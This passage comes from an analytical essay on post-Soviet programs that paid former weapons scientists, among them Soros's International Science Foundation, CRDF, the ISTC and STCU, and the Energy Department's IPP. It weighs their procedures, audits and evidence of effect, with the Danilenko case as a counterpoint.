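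When the IAEA's director general visited the building at Parchin in September 2015, there was no chamber inside. *The Missing Large Explosion Chamber at Parchin?* (Kelley, 2015) returned to the subject the same month. Satellite images supported earlier signs that a large cylinder had been at the site in the summer of 2000. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives, but the samples the IAEA analyzed did not support this. Iran had rebuilt and landscaped much of the site since 2012, which the IAEA said had seriously undermined its ability to verify anything there.

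The IAEA judged that before the end of 2003 Iran had an organization suited to coordinating work relevant to a nuclear weapon. According to The Iran Primer's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program*, this work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some skills. The IAEA had no credible indications of such work after 2009. If Danilenko did help the program, it had still not built a weapon by the time of this assessment.

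The IAEA's final assessment drew criticism from both sides. LobeLog's *IAEA* complained that the agency had left out Danilenko's testimony that the chamber in his book was for making nanodiamonds, and that it had turned down an Iranian invitation to Marivan, where one of the most important experiments had allegedly taken place. Truthout's *IAEA's Final Report on Iran Nuclear Program Defends Discredited Parchin Cylinder Claims* accused the IAEA of clinging to the claim about the foreign expert even though Iran had submitted strong evidence against it. Iran Watch's *Questions Remain in “Final” Report on Iran’s Alleged Weapons Work* made nearly the opposite complaint, that on most issues the IAEA had merely repeated its evidence from 2011 because Iran had disclosed so little. Iran Watch is right about Danilenko, at least, since the only new information about him in the final assessment is Iran's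 confirmation that he had been in Iran.

### What a grant program could have done

It is not known whether any Western program ever offered Danilenko money. He would have been difficult to reach. He left Chelyabinsk-70 in 1991 at the latest, before any of the programs existed, and without an institute's backing he would not have qualified for a grant. The science center in Kyiv opened only in the year he went to the Iranian embassy, when he was a businessman in his sixties.

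A research grant may also not have been what he needed. If Albright and colleagues are right about his finances, he had a factory but almost no customers. A Western buyer for his diamonds might have done more to keep him away from the embassy than a few hundred dollars a month for research. IPP, which had company partners, came closer to offering that kind of help, but it too worked through the weapons institutes.

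Danilenko's case is awkward for the idea of redirection because he had already done what the programs wanted weapons scientists to do. He had left a warhead institute, started a company and turned something he had learned there into a civilian product, which he then offered to Iran. A scientist who moves into civilian work keeps his old knowledge, and if the new work is close to the old, it gives him a respectable reason to deal with foreign buyers who may want both the product and the weapons knowledge. This does not make redirection a mistake, since without a company Danilenko might have had even more reason to look for a buyer. But a program has to keep paying attention to scientists after they move into civilian work, especially if their businesses are doing badly.

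Danilenko would have been easy to overlook in any case. The US government's early count of 500 potential program leaders would have missed a technical specialist like him. Anyone who checked his background in 1995 would have found patents and a factory related to diamonds. To see the risk, they would have had to ask what else he had learned at Chelyabinsk-70, much of which was secret.

Even a careful check of the contract might not have helped, because lectures on explosions can be useful to both diamond makers and bomb designers, and the lecturer may not know which group they are teaching.

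## Getting money to scientists quickly: the Soros foundation and CRDF

The earliest large program for scientists across the former Soviet Union was private. On 9 December 1992 George Soros announced that he would spend $100 million over two years on basic research and science education there, through the new International Science Foundation (ISF). Physics Today reported that no government was spending nearly as much on this, and Soros said his gift equaled 20 percent of Russia's annual science budget at the exchange rate of the time. Russia and the Western donors had signed the ISTC agreement twelve days before his announcement, but the ISTC did not open until March 1994. By then the ISF had paid about 26,000 people.

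The ISF had no parliament to persuade. It also saved time by not judging anyone's research before sending the first payments.

### A rule instead of a committee

Soros could not simply use the existing channels. *Russian Basic Science After Ten Years of Transition and Foreign Support* (Dezhina and Graham, 2002) explains that the Soviet state had funded science through block grants and contracts, without peer review. Institutes would probably have used the money to pay overdue wages. Banks were also risky. *US Will Not Fund Soros Project*, in The Moscow Times, reports that an audit at the Cultural Initiative, Soros's other major foundation in Russia, found $14 million improperly placed in small Russian banks.

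The ISF therefore gave dollars to individual scientists. According to *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2011), applicants had to list three articles published since 1988, either in international journals or in about a hundred leading Soviet ones. They also had to sign a statement that they intended to spend most of 1993 on their research, had not worked abroad for more than three months in 1992, and had earned no more than $1,000 that year. Every applicant who met these conditions got $500. The ISF started paying four months after it announced the program.

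For most recipients, $500 was about a year's salary. The average Russian wage in 1993 was around $26 a month, and many scientists later said they had spent the money on basic living costs. One chemist wrote to Soros that the grant would let him "survive at least during a year in science." The program's 26,000 grants cost about $13 million in total, roughly twice the planned $6 million that Europhysics News (1993) had reported in January.

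The publication rule was hard to corrupt because outsiders could check it. A director could not put a friend on the list, and there was no committee to lobby. A scientist with only two articles could still have rushed out a third, since the ISF took applications for several months after the announcement, but he would have needed a journal to accept it. The other conditions relied on trust, and nobody checked whether grantees spent the year on research.

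The ISF was similarly careful with a second payment, of $1,000, for the research teams of about 2,000 leading scientists. It chose the leaders with a score based on how often the journals they had published in were cited. Each leader could name up to four colleagues to receive at most $300 each, but could not name administrative superiors or close relatives.

In 1992 two physicists, Okun and Voloshin, had proposed a rival plan for an international fund that would give $20,000 to $25,000 to each of the leading researchers in basic science, Physics Today reported. They estimated that there were 2,000 to 7,000 such researchers and that the fund would need about $100 million a year. Grants of that size could have kept a laboratory running, but someone would have had to choose the recipients, and most scientists would have received nothing. Because wages were so low in 1993, I think Soros's choice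 to pay many people a little was better for an emergency, though it could not replace a research budget.

After the first payments, the ISF moved on to research grants. Webb's *Societies Aid In Large Scale Effort To Support Russian Science* reports that more than 200 American and European scientists helped review the proposals, and that one round was due to fund about 900 proposals with $45 million to $50 million. The grants ranged from $10,000 to $100,000. By 1995 some 3,500 teams had received one, according to the National Research Council. The ISF also paid for travel to conferences and supplied libraries with scientific journals.

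Soros reportedly spent over $250 million on the ISF, but he had always meant it as a stopgap. Gwynne's *George Soros Reduces Scope Of His International Science Foundation* reports that Soros cut it back after about three years because he did not want to become a permanent funder. The ISF's main worry was that other donors had not followed with lasting grants. It stopped making grants in 1996 and closed in 1999. Many of its records, including the original applications, were then destroyed, which made it harder to study what the money had achieved.

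### Whom the rule left out

The rule worked for scientists whom the state had allowed to publish. But Dezhina and Graham estimate that the military received about 75 percent of all Soviet research resources. A warhead designer could have written classified reports for thirty years and have no articles to list. Of Danilenko's first two open papers, only the one from 1989 was recent enough to count. Engineers and technicians, whom some foreign weapons programs needed most, were even less likely to have published.

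A weapons scientist who also did some open research could qualify under the rule, because the eligible Soviet journals included titles on virology, microbiology and the physics of combustion and explosions. But none of the conditions concerned weapons work, and the surviving lists of grantees give only details such as names, cities and fields, so they do not show how many grantees had worked on weapons.

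A similar rule for weapons scientists would have needed something as easy to check as a publication. The obvious choice was a record of employment at a weapons institute, but Russia did not want to hand over names. Donors could therefore either quickly pay a large group that contained some weapons scientists or spend much longer finding out who the weapons scientists were. Soros lost little by choosing speed because he wanted to save basic science. The ISF's speed would have been much less useful to a government worried about bomb designers.

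Donors can also find people through personal contacts. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Simons Foundation, an American private funder, and its advisers located active researchers through former classmates and colleagues and invited each one to apply. More than 430 applied, according to the foundation's *Support for Ukrainian Scientists Keeps Research and Collaboration Alive* (2025). This method avoids an arbitrary publication threshold, but it favors well-connected people, and scientists in closed cities had few contacts abroad.

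### What $500 did to a career

Ganguli compared scientists just on either side of the threshold. For example, a physicist who published one article in 1988 and two in 1992 would have had three recent articles and qualified, while a physicist with an almost identical career who published one in 1987 and two in 1992 would have had only two and not qualified. Comparing everyone who received a grant with everyone who did not would reveal little about its effect, because the grantees had already published more.

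She collected publication records from the Web of Science, a database of journal articles, and matched them to lists of grantees in a Budapest archive. Of the scientists closest to the threshold, 386 had just missed it and 543 had just met it. The two groups had similar publication records before the grants and had been in science for about the same length of time. She counted a scientist as still in science if he published at least one article in the period, and as an emigrant if an article gave a foreign address for him.

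| Outcome | Just below the threshold | Just above the threshold | Estimated effect of receiving a grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles, 1994 to 1997 | 1.65 | 1.97 | 1.9 more |
| Articles, 1998 to 2002 | 1.86 | 2.33 | 2.9 more (weak evidence) |
| Still publishing, 1994 to 1997 | 60% | 62% | No clear effect |
| Still publishing, 1998 to 2002 | 50% | 55% | 41 percentage points more |
| Emigrated after 1993, among those still publishing | 10% | 9% | No clear effect |

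The estimated effects are much larger than the differences between the two groups because few of the eligible scientists near the threshold had a grant. Only 26 percent of those just above the threshold appear on the lists of grantees, compared with 11 percent of those just below it, who probably appear because of confused names or gaps in the database. Meeting the threshold therefore raised the chance of having a grant by only about 15 percentage points. It raised the share still publishing in 1998 to 2002 by about 6 points. If the grants caused that whole difference, they kept about 40 percent of the additional recipients in science (6 divided by 15). Ganguli's estimate of 41 points comes from a similar calculation that uses a larger sample of 2,602 scientists and allows for trends on each side of the threshold.

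This method also multiplies any error by about seven. For example, 71 percent of the scientists just above the threshold were in Russia, compared with 64 percent of those just below, and Russians might have found it easier to stay in science for other reasons. Ganguli checked her method by moving the threshold to four articles, which should not have affected who got a grant, and found no jump in later publications. In a second analysis, she followed the same 929 scientists from year to year. After 1993, eligible scientists published about 20 percent more per year than ineligible ones, though the statistical evidence was weak. I trust the direction of the effect on publishing more than its exact size. The journal version, Ganguli's *Saving Soviet Science* (2017), also concludes that the grants more than doubled publications for scientists near the threshold and kept people in science.

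The grants clearly helped people stay in science outside Moscow, where scientists had fewer other ways to earn a living, but Ganguli found no such effect in Moscow. The grants do seem to have reduced emigration from Moscow, by an estimated 32 percentage points among scientists who kept publishing. That figure is hard to take literally, since only 10 percent of all the scientists just below the threshold who kept publishing had emigrated.

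The team grants had the opposite effect on emigration. Ganguli matched 1,027 team leaders who received a grant with similar scientists who did not. The recipients published 8 or 9 percent more, but 21 percent later emigrated, compared with 16 percent of the others. She suggests that the grants kept recipients productive enough to get jobs abroad later.

### What this says about weapons knowledge

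Ganguli's results suggest that a small sum can change what scientists do when their wages have collapsed, which is one step in the argument for redirection. Her finding for scientists outside Moscow is encouraging because most closed cities were also far from the capital's jobs and foundations. But she studied scientists who published openly, and bomb designers had different skills to sell and different buyers.

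Her data also could not have shown whether a grantee sold his expertise to a foreign weapons program. A grantee who went to work on missiles in Iran would probably have stopped publishing, and she would have counted him as having left science. If he had instead stayed at his institute and advised a foreign program by e-mail, she would have counted him as a success.

Even ordinary emigration is hard to detect from publications. Dezhina and Graham report that only 20 to 40 percent of the researchers who emigrated in 1992 and 1993 remained in science abroad. If later emigrants were similar, Ganguli's method would have missed most of them. The same problem arose in Ukraine, where Ganguli and Waldinger (2023) found in *War and Science in Ukraine* that 5.4 percent of leading scientists had published from a foreign address since the invasion, while a survey of a different group put emigration at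 18.9 percent. They still recommend small grants for scientists who stay in Ukraine, partly because of the Soros results. That is reasonable advice for preserving a country's science, but whether such grants stop people from selling secrets remains an open question.

### CRDF: joint grants and a way to pay

The US Congress had authorized a more selective kind of help shortly before Soros made his announcement. The FREEDOM Support Act of 1992 provided for a foundation that would give scientists in the former Soviet states an alternative to emigration and help move defense research into civilian work. It took until 1995 to set up. President Clinton announced the Civilian Research and Development Foundation (CRDF) in Moscow that May, with $5 million each from Soros and the Defense Department. Soros's own foundation stopped making grants not long afterward.

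CRDF, a nonprofit outside the government, funded joint projects between American researchers and colleagues in 12 former Soviet states, according to its award record on Grantome, a database of research grants. Applicants competed, and reviewers judged the merit of each proposal. This was slower than counting articles, but it gave each project an American partner who could judge the quality of the work. The approach also favored scientists who had contacts in the United States or could make them, which was harder for people from secret institutes.

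By its own count, CRDF had made nearly 3,000 grants to more than 13,000 scientists by 2010. Only about 2,500 of them, or a fifth, were former weapons researchers, because CRDF was also meant to support civilian science and business. In its first year, the ISF had reached twice as many people as CRDF had by 2010, but it did not know how many of them had worked on weapons. CRDF knew more about its grantees and could give them more money, about $8,000 each on average.

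CRDF's work as a channel for other organizations to pay scientists became at least as important as its own programs. The ISF had started to take on a similar role, as the title of Cioffi's *Soros's International Science Foundation to Serve as a Conduit of Aid* (1994) indicates. CRDF had some tax exemptions and agreements with the governments concerned, so a US agency could use it instead of negotiating its own arrangements in each country. For a percentage fee, CRDF paid the scientists, imported equipment and oversaw the project. By 2010 it had handled more than 1,100 projects for other organizations, worth over $195 million, almost twice what it had committed to its own programs.

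The Defense, State and Energy Departments all used CRDF for nonproliferation work. Because of a tax exemption, more of each grant could reach the scientist, and sharing one payment office saved each program the cost of building its own. Each program still had to decide whom to pay and check that they had done the work.

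## Running a grant program for weapons scientists: the ISTC and its Ukrainian counterpart

The ISTC dealt with both tasks project by project. A weapons institute proposed civilian research and named the people who would do it. The host government and the donors each had to approve the proposal. The center then paid the scientists directly and kept the right to inspect their work. This was much slower than Soros's $500 grants, but the donors knew whom they were paying and roughly what those people used to do.

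### Why the center took two years to open

The United States, Germany and Russia proposed the center in February 1992. The European Community soon took Germany's place, and Japan joined. The talks went quickly until the middle of the year, when the parties had to wait for translations into all of the Community's official languages. Alessi and Lehman think this short delay was damaging, because it pushed the agreement into the conflict between Yeltsin and the Russian parliament. Alessi was the first American on the center's governing board, and Lehman chaired the board when they wrote.

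The four parties signed the agreement on 27 November 1992. According to CORDIS's *Agreement on international science and technology centre*, the American and Japanese governments had already finished their approval procedures, and the Community's regulations followed on 21 December, which left only Russia to ratify.

The National Research Council reports that as many as five committees of the Russian parliament took up the agreement. Apart from the objections about spying and secret sites, members worried that Russians would lose the rights to their inventions, and that a clause allowing the center to earn a profit would enable illegal currency deals. The parties dealt with many of these points in a draft statute in February 1993. Opponents then objected that the center could later change the statute without asking parliament, and the government had to promise to consult parliament first.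 Parliament had still not ratified the agreement when Yeltsin dissolved the legislature that autumn. In December the four parties signed the protocol that let the center open without ratification.

Glenn Schweitzer came from the US National Academy of Sciences in 1992 to be the center's first executive director. While the politicians argued, he and his colleagues found offices in an institute of Minatom, Russia's atomic energy ministry, wrote the center's procedures and prepared project proposals. This work allowed the board to approve projects for thousands of scientists at its first meeting in March 1994. But the center had paid nobody during the first two years after the Soviet collapse, when the fear of a mass departure was greatest.

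### From proposal to payment

The National Research Council's *Statute of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) reprints the rules that the center's board adopted on 17 March 1994. Anyone could submit a proposal, but a typical one came from a large weapons institute working with several others. Each proposal had to describe the research, list the participants and divide the costs into salaries, equipment, materials, travel and overhead. The institute later had to report its spending under the same headings, which made it harder to spend salary money on something else. Most applicants had never competed for a grant, so the center's project managers spent a lot of time helping them write proposals.

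The proposal then needed the consent of the government where the work would take place. If the government did not answer within 30 days, the executive director told the board but could not send the proposal forward, so a government could block a project by not replying. This step let Russia keep its most sensitive people and topics out of the program, and it meant that donors saw only the proposals Russian officials had cleared. In return, each proposal had to include assurances that donors could monitor and audit the work.

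The proposal also listed each scientist's name, specialty and experience, and according to GAO both centers used codes to classify weapons expertise. Russia had been reluctant to give the United States a list of its experts, but through the ISTC it released names one team at a time, and only those of people it was willing to let foreign funders pay.

These declarations were meant to stop institutes from giving the grants to staff who had no weapons knowledge to sell. The center set no minimum share of weapons scientists, so each donor made its own rule. The National Research Council's *The ISTC After Two Years* (1996) reports that the United States required 60 percent of a project's personnel to have weapons experience. Alessi and Lehman describe a looser rule two years later. Weapons scientists had to be in the majority if the United States paid for the whole project, but could be fewer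 than half if it shared the cost. Other scientists were welcome because the weapons scientists often needed help with research outside their own fields.

Next, the center sent the proposal to each party's scientific advisers, who had 30 days to review it. In Washington, scientists from the nuclear weapons laboratories judged the quality of the research, and officials from the Defense, Energy and State Departments and the arms control agency judged whether it suited American policy. Another review covered whether the results might also be useful in weapons. Without that review, a donor could easily have paid for weapons research by mistake, because the applicants proposed work close to what they knew.

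The board decided by consensus, but the host states took no part in funding decisions. Each donor chose its own projects and could pay for one alone or share the cost. All the parties, including the United States, had agreed in 1992 not to pool their money. This made it easier for a government to defend the spending at home, but it also let each donor follow its own priorities.

Officially, the reviews took up to 45 days, and the board then had at least another 45 to consider a proposal. The board usually met about three times a year, so a proposal that just missed a meeting could wait four more months. The process was probably slower in practice, because the parties' own 1996 review found it "difficult or impossible" for the scientific advisers to meet their deadlines.

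The center also encouraged applicants to name a foreign collaborator. The National Research Council's committee strongly believed that scientists with more Western contacts would be less likely to accept offers from unfriendly governments. That is plausible, though the committee gave no evidence for it. Many collaborators did very little, and some made perhaps one short visit a year. Researchers at Arzamas-16 complained that Americans who had enthusiastically supported their proposals then hardly took part. One reason was that the center did not pay for collaborators' travel.

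Once the board had approved a project, the center signed an agreement with the institute and paid the scientists' salaries into their personal bank accounts. Russia did not tax the money. The institute could take no more than 10 percent of direct costs, excluding equipment and travel, for overhead, and Russia covered indirect costs such as the scientists' housing and health benefits. These rules kept institute directors from using the grant to pay overdue wages.

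The centers could not guarantee that a scientist's income rose by the full amount of the grant. The National Research Council notes that institute directors might move a grantee's ordinary salary to other employees to keep pay fairly equal. Where they did, the center's money helped people whom no donor had approved.

The scientists wrote quarterly reports. The project agreement gave the center and the donors the right, on at least 20 days' notice, "to carry out on-site monitoring and audit of all activities of the project." The agreement listed which rooms, equipment, records and people the inspectors could see, so the institute could keep them out of everything else. The institute had to make its records and staff available for up to two years after the project ended, and it had to return the money and equipment if it broke the agreement. Inspectors could check whether the scientists had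 done the work, and they also learned something about the institutes.

These rights depended on the host's cooperation. At Arzamas-16, some of the key equipment was in classified areas, and Russian researchers worried that visitors from countries without nuclear weapons were looking for weapons technology. According to a later White House review of the American program, auditors had to cancel audits in Uzbekistan because the government did not help with their visas. In 2001, however, GAO found that both centers were following their monitoring procedures and correcting problems that audits had revealed.

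### What a grant was worth

By mid-1998, the average ISTC project cost about $320,000 and lasted 30 months, according to Alessi and Lehman. Their totals of 593 projects and 21,000 people work out to about 35 people per project. The table shows what each person would have earned, assuming 65 percent of the money went to pay.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Average project | $320,000 |
| Pay at 65 percent | $208,000 |
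| Pay per month for the whole team | About $6,900 |
| Pay per month for each of 35 people | About $200 |

If the remaining money had all gone on equipment, travel and overhead, the institute could have taken at most about $21,000 for overhead.

A grant of $200 a month would have tripled the income of a mid-level researcher earning $100 if his institute kept paying him, or doubled it if the director gave his salary to someone else.

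The average also includes both people who worked on a project for most of the month and people who worked on one for only a few days. Senior scientists earned $20 to $22 a day in 2000, so $200 would have paid for nine or ten working days. That is a little under half a month, which fits the committee's finding that ISTC grants covered about half of a researcher's time on average.

According to the ISTC's annual report for 2005, the center paid $43.9 million directly to 24,984 scientists and team members that year, an average of about $1,760 each, or less than $150 a month. Russian wages had risen since the 1990s, so a grant of that size probably mattered less by then.

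### The center in Kyiv

Ukraine did not want to work through a center in Moscow, so on 25 October 1993 it signed its own agreement with the United States, Canada and Sweden. The text, in the National Research Council's *Agreement To Establish a Science and Technology Center in Ukraine* (1996), is very similar to the ISTC's but adds the cleanup of nuclear reactor accidents to the list of suitable work. Before the board could approve a project, both the government and the institute had to agree in writing to let the center examine the work on site and "inspect or audit, upon its request, any information, including records or documents" connected with it.

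Ukraine had fewer weapons institutes than Russia, and its experts knew more about missiles than about nuclear bombs. Their institutes had been part of a system run from Moscow, and independence cut them off from most of their customers, who were in other Soviet republics. By March 1996, Ukraine's 90,000 researchers and support staff had received almost no state pay for five months.

By that time the STCU had barely started. Its board first met in December 1995, more than two years after the parties signed the agreement, and approved 12 projects worth $1.6 million. The ISTC had taken only 16 months from signature to first meeting, despite the crisis that dissolved the Russian parliament. Intergovernmental centers were evidently slow to set up even without such a crisis.

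Security reviews also delayed grants. The National Research Council's *The Science and Technology Center in Ukraine* (1996) reports that the center had received 346 proposals by 15 May 1996, of which only 128 had passed the Ukrainian state security review. Donors could not yet evaluate the others. Scientists at the physics institute in Kharkiv, which had played a significant role in the Soviet weapons program, complained that 29 of the first 49 grants had gone to institutes in Kyiv. This was partly because many of Kharkiv's proposals were still in the security review when the board met. A review that takes longer for more secret work tends to delay money for the scientists who are a program's highest priority.

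The STCU also lacked the ISTC's committee of scientific advisers, and most of its staff seemed to have little scientific expertise. The National Research Council worried that the staff might care more about teaching Western attitudes to research than about nonproliferation. It also thought the United States was sending a poor signal by taking so long to appoint its own officials there.

### How many people the centers reached

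The 1996 figures in the table come from the National Research Council, the 1998 figures from Alessi and Lehman, and the 2005 figures from the ISTC.

| Date | Center | Projects | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1996 | ISTC | 236 funded so far | About 12,000 | About $140 million in contributions by the middle of the year |
| May 1996 | STCU | 49 approved so far | About 1,000 | $21.5 million in contributions |
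| Mid-1998 | ISTC | 593 funded so far | 21,000 | Nearly $175 million for projects |
| 2005 | ISTC | 163 new that year | 24,984 paid that year | $51.3 million for new projects |

Adding the totals for different years would count many scientists more than once, because they worked on several projects in a row. Each total also includes everyone who received any pay, however little.

A growing share of the money came from companies, agencies and other organizations that hired scientists through the ISTC. The center opened this "partners" program in 1997, and by 2005 partners were paying $21.5 million of the $51.3 million for new projects. Partners got untaxed research, low overhead and a binding contract. The program offered the center a way to survive as government funding fell, but a company had little reason to care whether the scientists it hired had worked on weapons.

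Schweitzer later wrote the center's history, *Containing Russia's Nuclear Firebirds* (Schweitzer, 2013). Its chapter titles describe a "fast start" from 1994 to 2000 and an "era of euphoria" from 2001 to 2006, after which the Moscow center began to unravel. Schweitzer (2012) put total contributions at more than $1 billion and the number of countries involved at 39. He credited the center with a central role in keeping dangerous knowledge from foreign agents, and according to the Wilson Center's *Containing Russia's Nuclear Firebirds*, he thinks its programs could be a model for many other countries. His judgment deserves attention because he knew the center well, but he also helped to build it and so may not be impartial.

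### The 1996 assessment

The National Research Council produced the most detailed early evaluation. Its committee visited Russia and Ukraine between November 1995 and May 1996, going to 13 institutes that took part in ISTC projects and meeting about 100 scientists. The committee concluded that the center had met its main objective of giving weapons scientists civilian work, and that the work was meaningful and of high quality. One grantee told the committee that the ISTC, unlike many institutions in Russia, was not corrupt.

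Some institutes depended on the grants far more than others. The ISTC provided 10 to 50 percent of the budget at some of the institutes the committee visited, but less than 2 percent at the Kurchatov Institute. At Arzamas-16, about 50 projects paid some 1,200 scientists for roughly half their time. The committee believed these scientists came from weapons work but admitted this was hard to verify.

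The committee criticized the center for doing little to help Russia move to a market economy, although part of the reason was that Russian industry had almost no money for new technology. It also criticized the workload of project managers, who each already looked after about 16 projects, a number that was rising. The committee suggested giving some of the monitoring to the foreign collaborators, although its interviews had shown that many of them rarely appeared. According to the National Academies' summary, it also recommended paying for communications equipment and working more with biological and chemical weapons institutes.

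Only 7 percent of the funded scientists had a background in biological or chemical weapons, and the committee thought this was too low for the threat. The institute at Obolensk had received five grants totaling just over $900,000. Researchers there acknowledged that many of the best scientists had left, but they did not know, or would not say, where those people had gone.

Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70 had received the most grants. The committee thought foreign recruitment was less of a risk at Arzamas-16 than elsewhere because the site was remote and the government tightly controlled its staff. The ISTC was therefore spending the most in places where the state already made it hard to leave. A donor could still defend this choice, since a single bomb designer recruited from Arzamas-16 might do more damage than many other scientists, and the committee sensed growing dissatisfaction there.

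The assessment is good evidence of how the center worked, but much weaker evidence of whether it prevented brain drain. The committee talked mainly to grant recipients and to directors who wanted more grants, and it did not compare the recipients with similar scientists who had received no grants. The Council was also not entirely independent of the center, because Schweitzer had come from the National Academy of Sciences, which belongs to the same organization as the Council.

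The National Research Council committee found no data showing that anyone with crucial weapons expertise had gone to a hostile state, but noted that nobody could measure this accurately. It described the ISTC as one contributing factor, alongside government control and the scientists' wish to stay in their own country. It also warned that the center could not stop determined espionage. Even one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave American bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, could cause damage.

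### A grantee's account

In *A Farewell to Particles*, the physicist Kosyakov (2023) writes that he worked on nuclear weapons at Arzamas-16 for about 20 years, moved to particle physics in 1991 and later managed three ISTC projects. He recalls modest equipment, foreign travel and grants of no more than $300 a month. He thought Washington was acting out of cold self-interest, but found the scientists and junior officials he dealt with enthusiastic and idealistic.

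Kosyakov has his own theory about whom the center was for, based on an analogy with physics. Random fluctuations in a system of N particles are about the size of the square root of N, so he reasons that an institute with 10,000 employees has about 100 restless people who matter. The rest, he says, will stay put if they get a little money and believe that everyone else is worse off. Some of the 100 want power, so the state can make them managers. The others are creative people with no talent for bureaucracy. A competition for research grants would draw them out and, in his words, "lead the restless mind from dangerous directions."

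The formula is more of a joke than a method, since there is no reason restless people should follow the statistics of particles. It would give about 140 people among the 20,000 employees of Arzamas-16, where the center was paying 1,200. But he may be right that only a small minority would ever have looked for a foreign buyer. If so, most grants went to people who would have stayed anyway, though donors could not easily have identified them. Asking for proposals at least encouraged the more enterprising scientists to come forward, which a fixed list of names would not have done.

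Kosyakov had stopped working on weapons three years before the ISTC opened, so he did not need a grant to move into civilian research. A grant could still help him stay in Sarov, formerly Arzamas-16.

### The complaint about part-time work

In 1995 GAO gave the center a generally favorable review but noted that its grants did not necessarily cover all of a scientist's time. Most grantees still worked at institutes that developed weapons, so they could have spent the rest of their time on weapons research. Some American newspapers that had seen a draft went further and implied that US money might be supporting Russian weapons work.

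The National Research Council's committee found no evidence that ISTC funds had paid for military work. The center's officials accepted that many grants supported only part-time work, but they said they had never intended to stop everyone from working on Russia's own weapons. Their goal was to make scientists less likely to sell their knowledge to someone else.

By that standard, the program succeeded if a physicist spent half the week on Russian warheads and the other half on a laser for finding gas leaks (a real ISTC project at Arzamas-16), because he had two sources of income and remained under Russian state control. It would have failed if he had used his free time to advise a foreign weapons program, but the center's auditors could not have distinguished between the two cases.

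The complaint is more convincing when it comes to money. If a grant covered half of a designer's income, his institute could afford to keep him on for weapons work even when its own budget had collapsed. Arzamas-16 had not really reduced its scientific staff by 1996, despite its budget cuts. The ISTC was only one reason, as the government also restricted movement and there were few jobs elsewhere. Still, Kosyakov writes that Russia's nuclear weapons centers largely owed their survival in the 1990s to Presidents George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton. He means American policy as a whole, including pressure on Yeltsin's government to keep funding the centers.

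Some of the civilian research was also close to weapons work. In 2005, a US-funded project at Sarov was building a test stand to study how metal shells collapse inward under powerful electric currents. As part of the project, Russian scientists and colleagues from Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, ran three joint experiments on how shock waves damage materials. Bomb designers need to understand both subjects. The project was open to American scientists and did not have to involve secrets, but it probably helped the Russians stay in practice.

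The American government accepted these side effects because it was more afraid that the weapons institutes would fall apart and their staff would scatter. Full-time grants would have left scientists less time for other work, but the same money would have supported only about half as many people. Russia would also have had to approve each project, and it might well have refused to let foreigners hire its bomb designers full-time.

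## Checking that the money reaches weapons scientists

The ISTC relied on Russian institutes to say which staff had worked on weapons. The US Energy Department's Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP) used much the same information but put it through up to ten reviews. In 2007 GAO auditors checked the payment records of 97 IPP projects and found that more than half of the recipients had never claimed weapons experience.

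### How IPP was supposed to work

IPP began in 1994 to supplement weapons scientists' pay in the short term and later create private-sector jobs for them. At first, American national laboratories worked directly with former Soviet institutes so that the money would start moving quickly. Later the department required each project to have an American partner company that matched the government's contribution in cash or in kind. By October 2007 the program had 929 projects, including drafts and completed ones, at about 200 institutes.

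A scientist at one of the American laboratories usually prepared the proposal, listing the participants and putting each in one of three categories: direct experience with WMD, experience with the underlying technologies, or no relevant experience. At least 60 percent of the participants had to have relevant experience from before 1991. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), the following people and organizations were then meant to assess the participants' backgrounds:

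| Stage | Reviewer |
|---|---|
| 1 | The laboratory scientist in charge of the project |
| 2 | A joint board of the laboratories and its technical committees |
| 3 | The chairperson of that board |
| 4 | The Energy Department, in a preliminary review |
| 5 | Other US agencies, including the State and Defense Departments |
| 6 | The Energy Department, which approved and certified the project |
| 7 | The organization that would pay the scientists (CRDF, the ISTC or the STCU) |
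| 8 | The Energy Department again, before work started |
| 9 | The Energy Department at the end of each year, for projects lasting several years |
| 10 | The Defense Contract Audit Agency, for selected projects |

### The 1999 audit

Several of these checks began after GAO first audited the program, in February 1999. IPP had spent $63.5 million by June 1998. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) reports that $39.8 million of this, or 63 percent, stayed in the United States, mostly at the national laboratories. Only $23.7 million reached the institutes, and GAO could not tell how much of that the scientists received after overhead, taxes and fees.

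The Arms Control Association's *Maintaining the Proliferation Fight In the Former Soviet Union*, a defense of the program, says that scientists in Russia received on average less than half of the money sent there. If that was true everywhere the program sent money, less than $12 million reached scientists, or under 19 cents of every program dollar. The article also says that American laboratory scientists earned far more than Russian ones, and that the tighter management GAO wanted would take up more of the Americans' time, so better checking could have increased the American share of the money.

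GAO found that IPP had employed weapons scientists on research but had not turned the research into lasting jobs. *Building a Better Cockroach Toxin* (Government Executive, 1999) reports that one project spent nearly $300,000 on a cockroach toxin from Russian biological warfare institutes, which American researchers could not replicate. Program officials did not always know how many people they were paying or whether the key scientists were among them, and some managers preferred not to ask.

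The department responded by capping the laboratories' share of each project at 35 percent, paying scientists directly and tax-free, and bringing in outside auditors. Congress wrote a 35 percent cap into law and prohibited the department from using IPP money to supplement the income of scientists and engineers who had never worked on WMD or missiles to deliver them. Read literally, the prohibition was hard to reconcile with the department's own rule, under which 40 percent of participants did not need a weapons background.

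### The 2007 audit

For its second audit, GAO selected 207 projects. It could not use 42 that had not yet paid anyone, 14 that were inactive, and 54 that were too old or had poor records. The remaining 97 projects had paid 6,453 people a total of $25.1 million. GAO looked at what each person had earned, when they were born, and what weapons experience they had declared on their payment paperwork. The table's averages and its row for people who claimed experience are calculated from GAO's totals.

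| Group | People | Total pay | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6,453 | $25.1 million | $3,900 |
| Claimed no WMD experience | 3,472 (54%) | $10.1 million | $2,900 |
| Claimed WMD experience | 2,981 (46%) | $15.0 million | $5,000 |
| Born in 1970 or later | 972 (15%) | $3.6 million | $3,700 |

The average of $3,900 covers one person's work on a whole project. Spread over two or three years, that is $1,300 to $1,950 a year, close to what the ISTC paid per person in 2005.

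People who claimed weapons experience earned about 70 percent more than the others and received 60 percent of the total, so their share of the money was larger than their share of the participants. Still, 58 of the 97 projects broke the department's rule on the share of participants with weapons experience. On a $1 million project to develop an accelerator, 66 of the 75 people paid had not claimed any weapons experience. The 972 youngest participants were at most 21 when the Soviet Union broke up, so they probably hadn't worked on its weapons.

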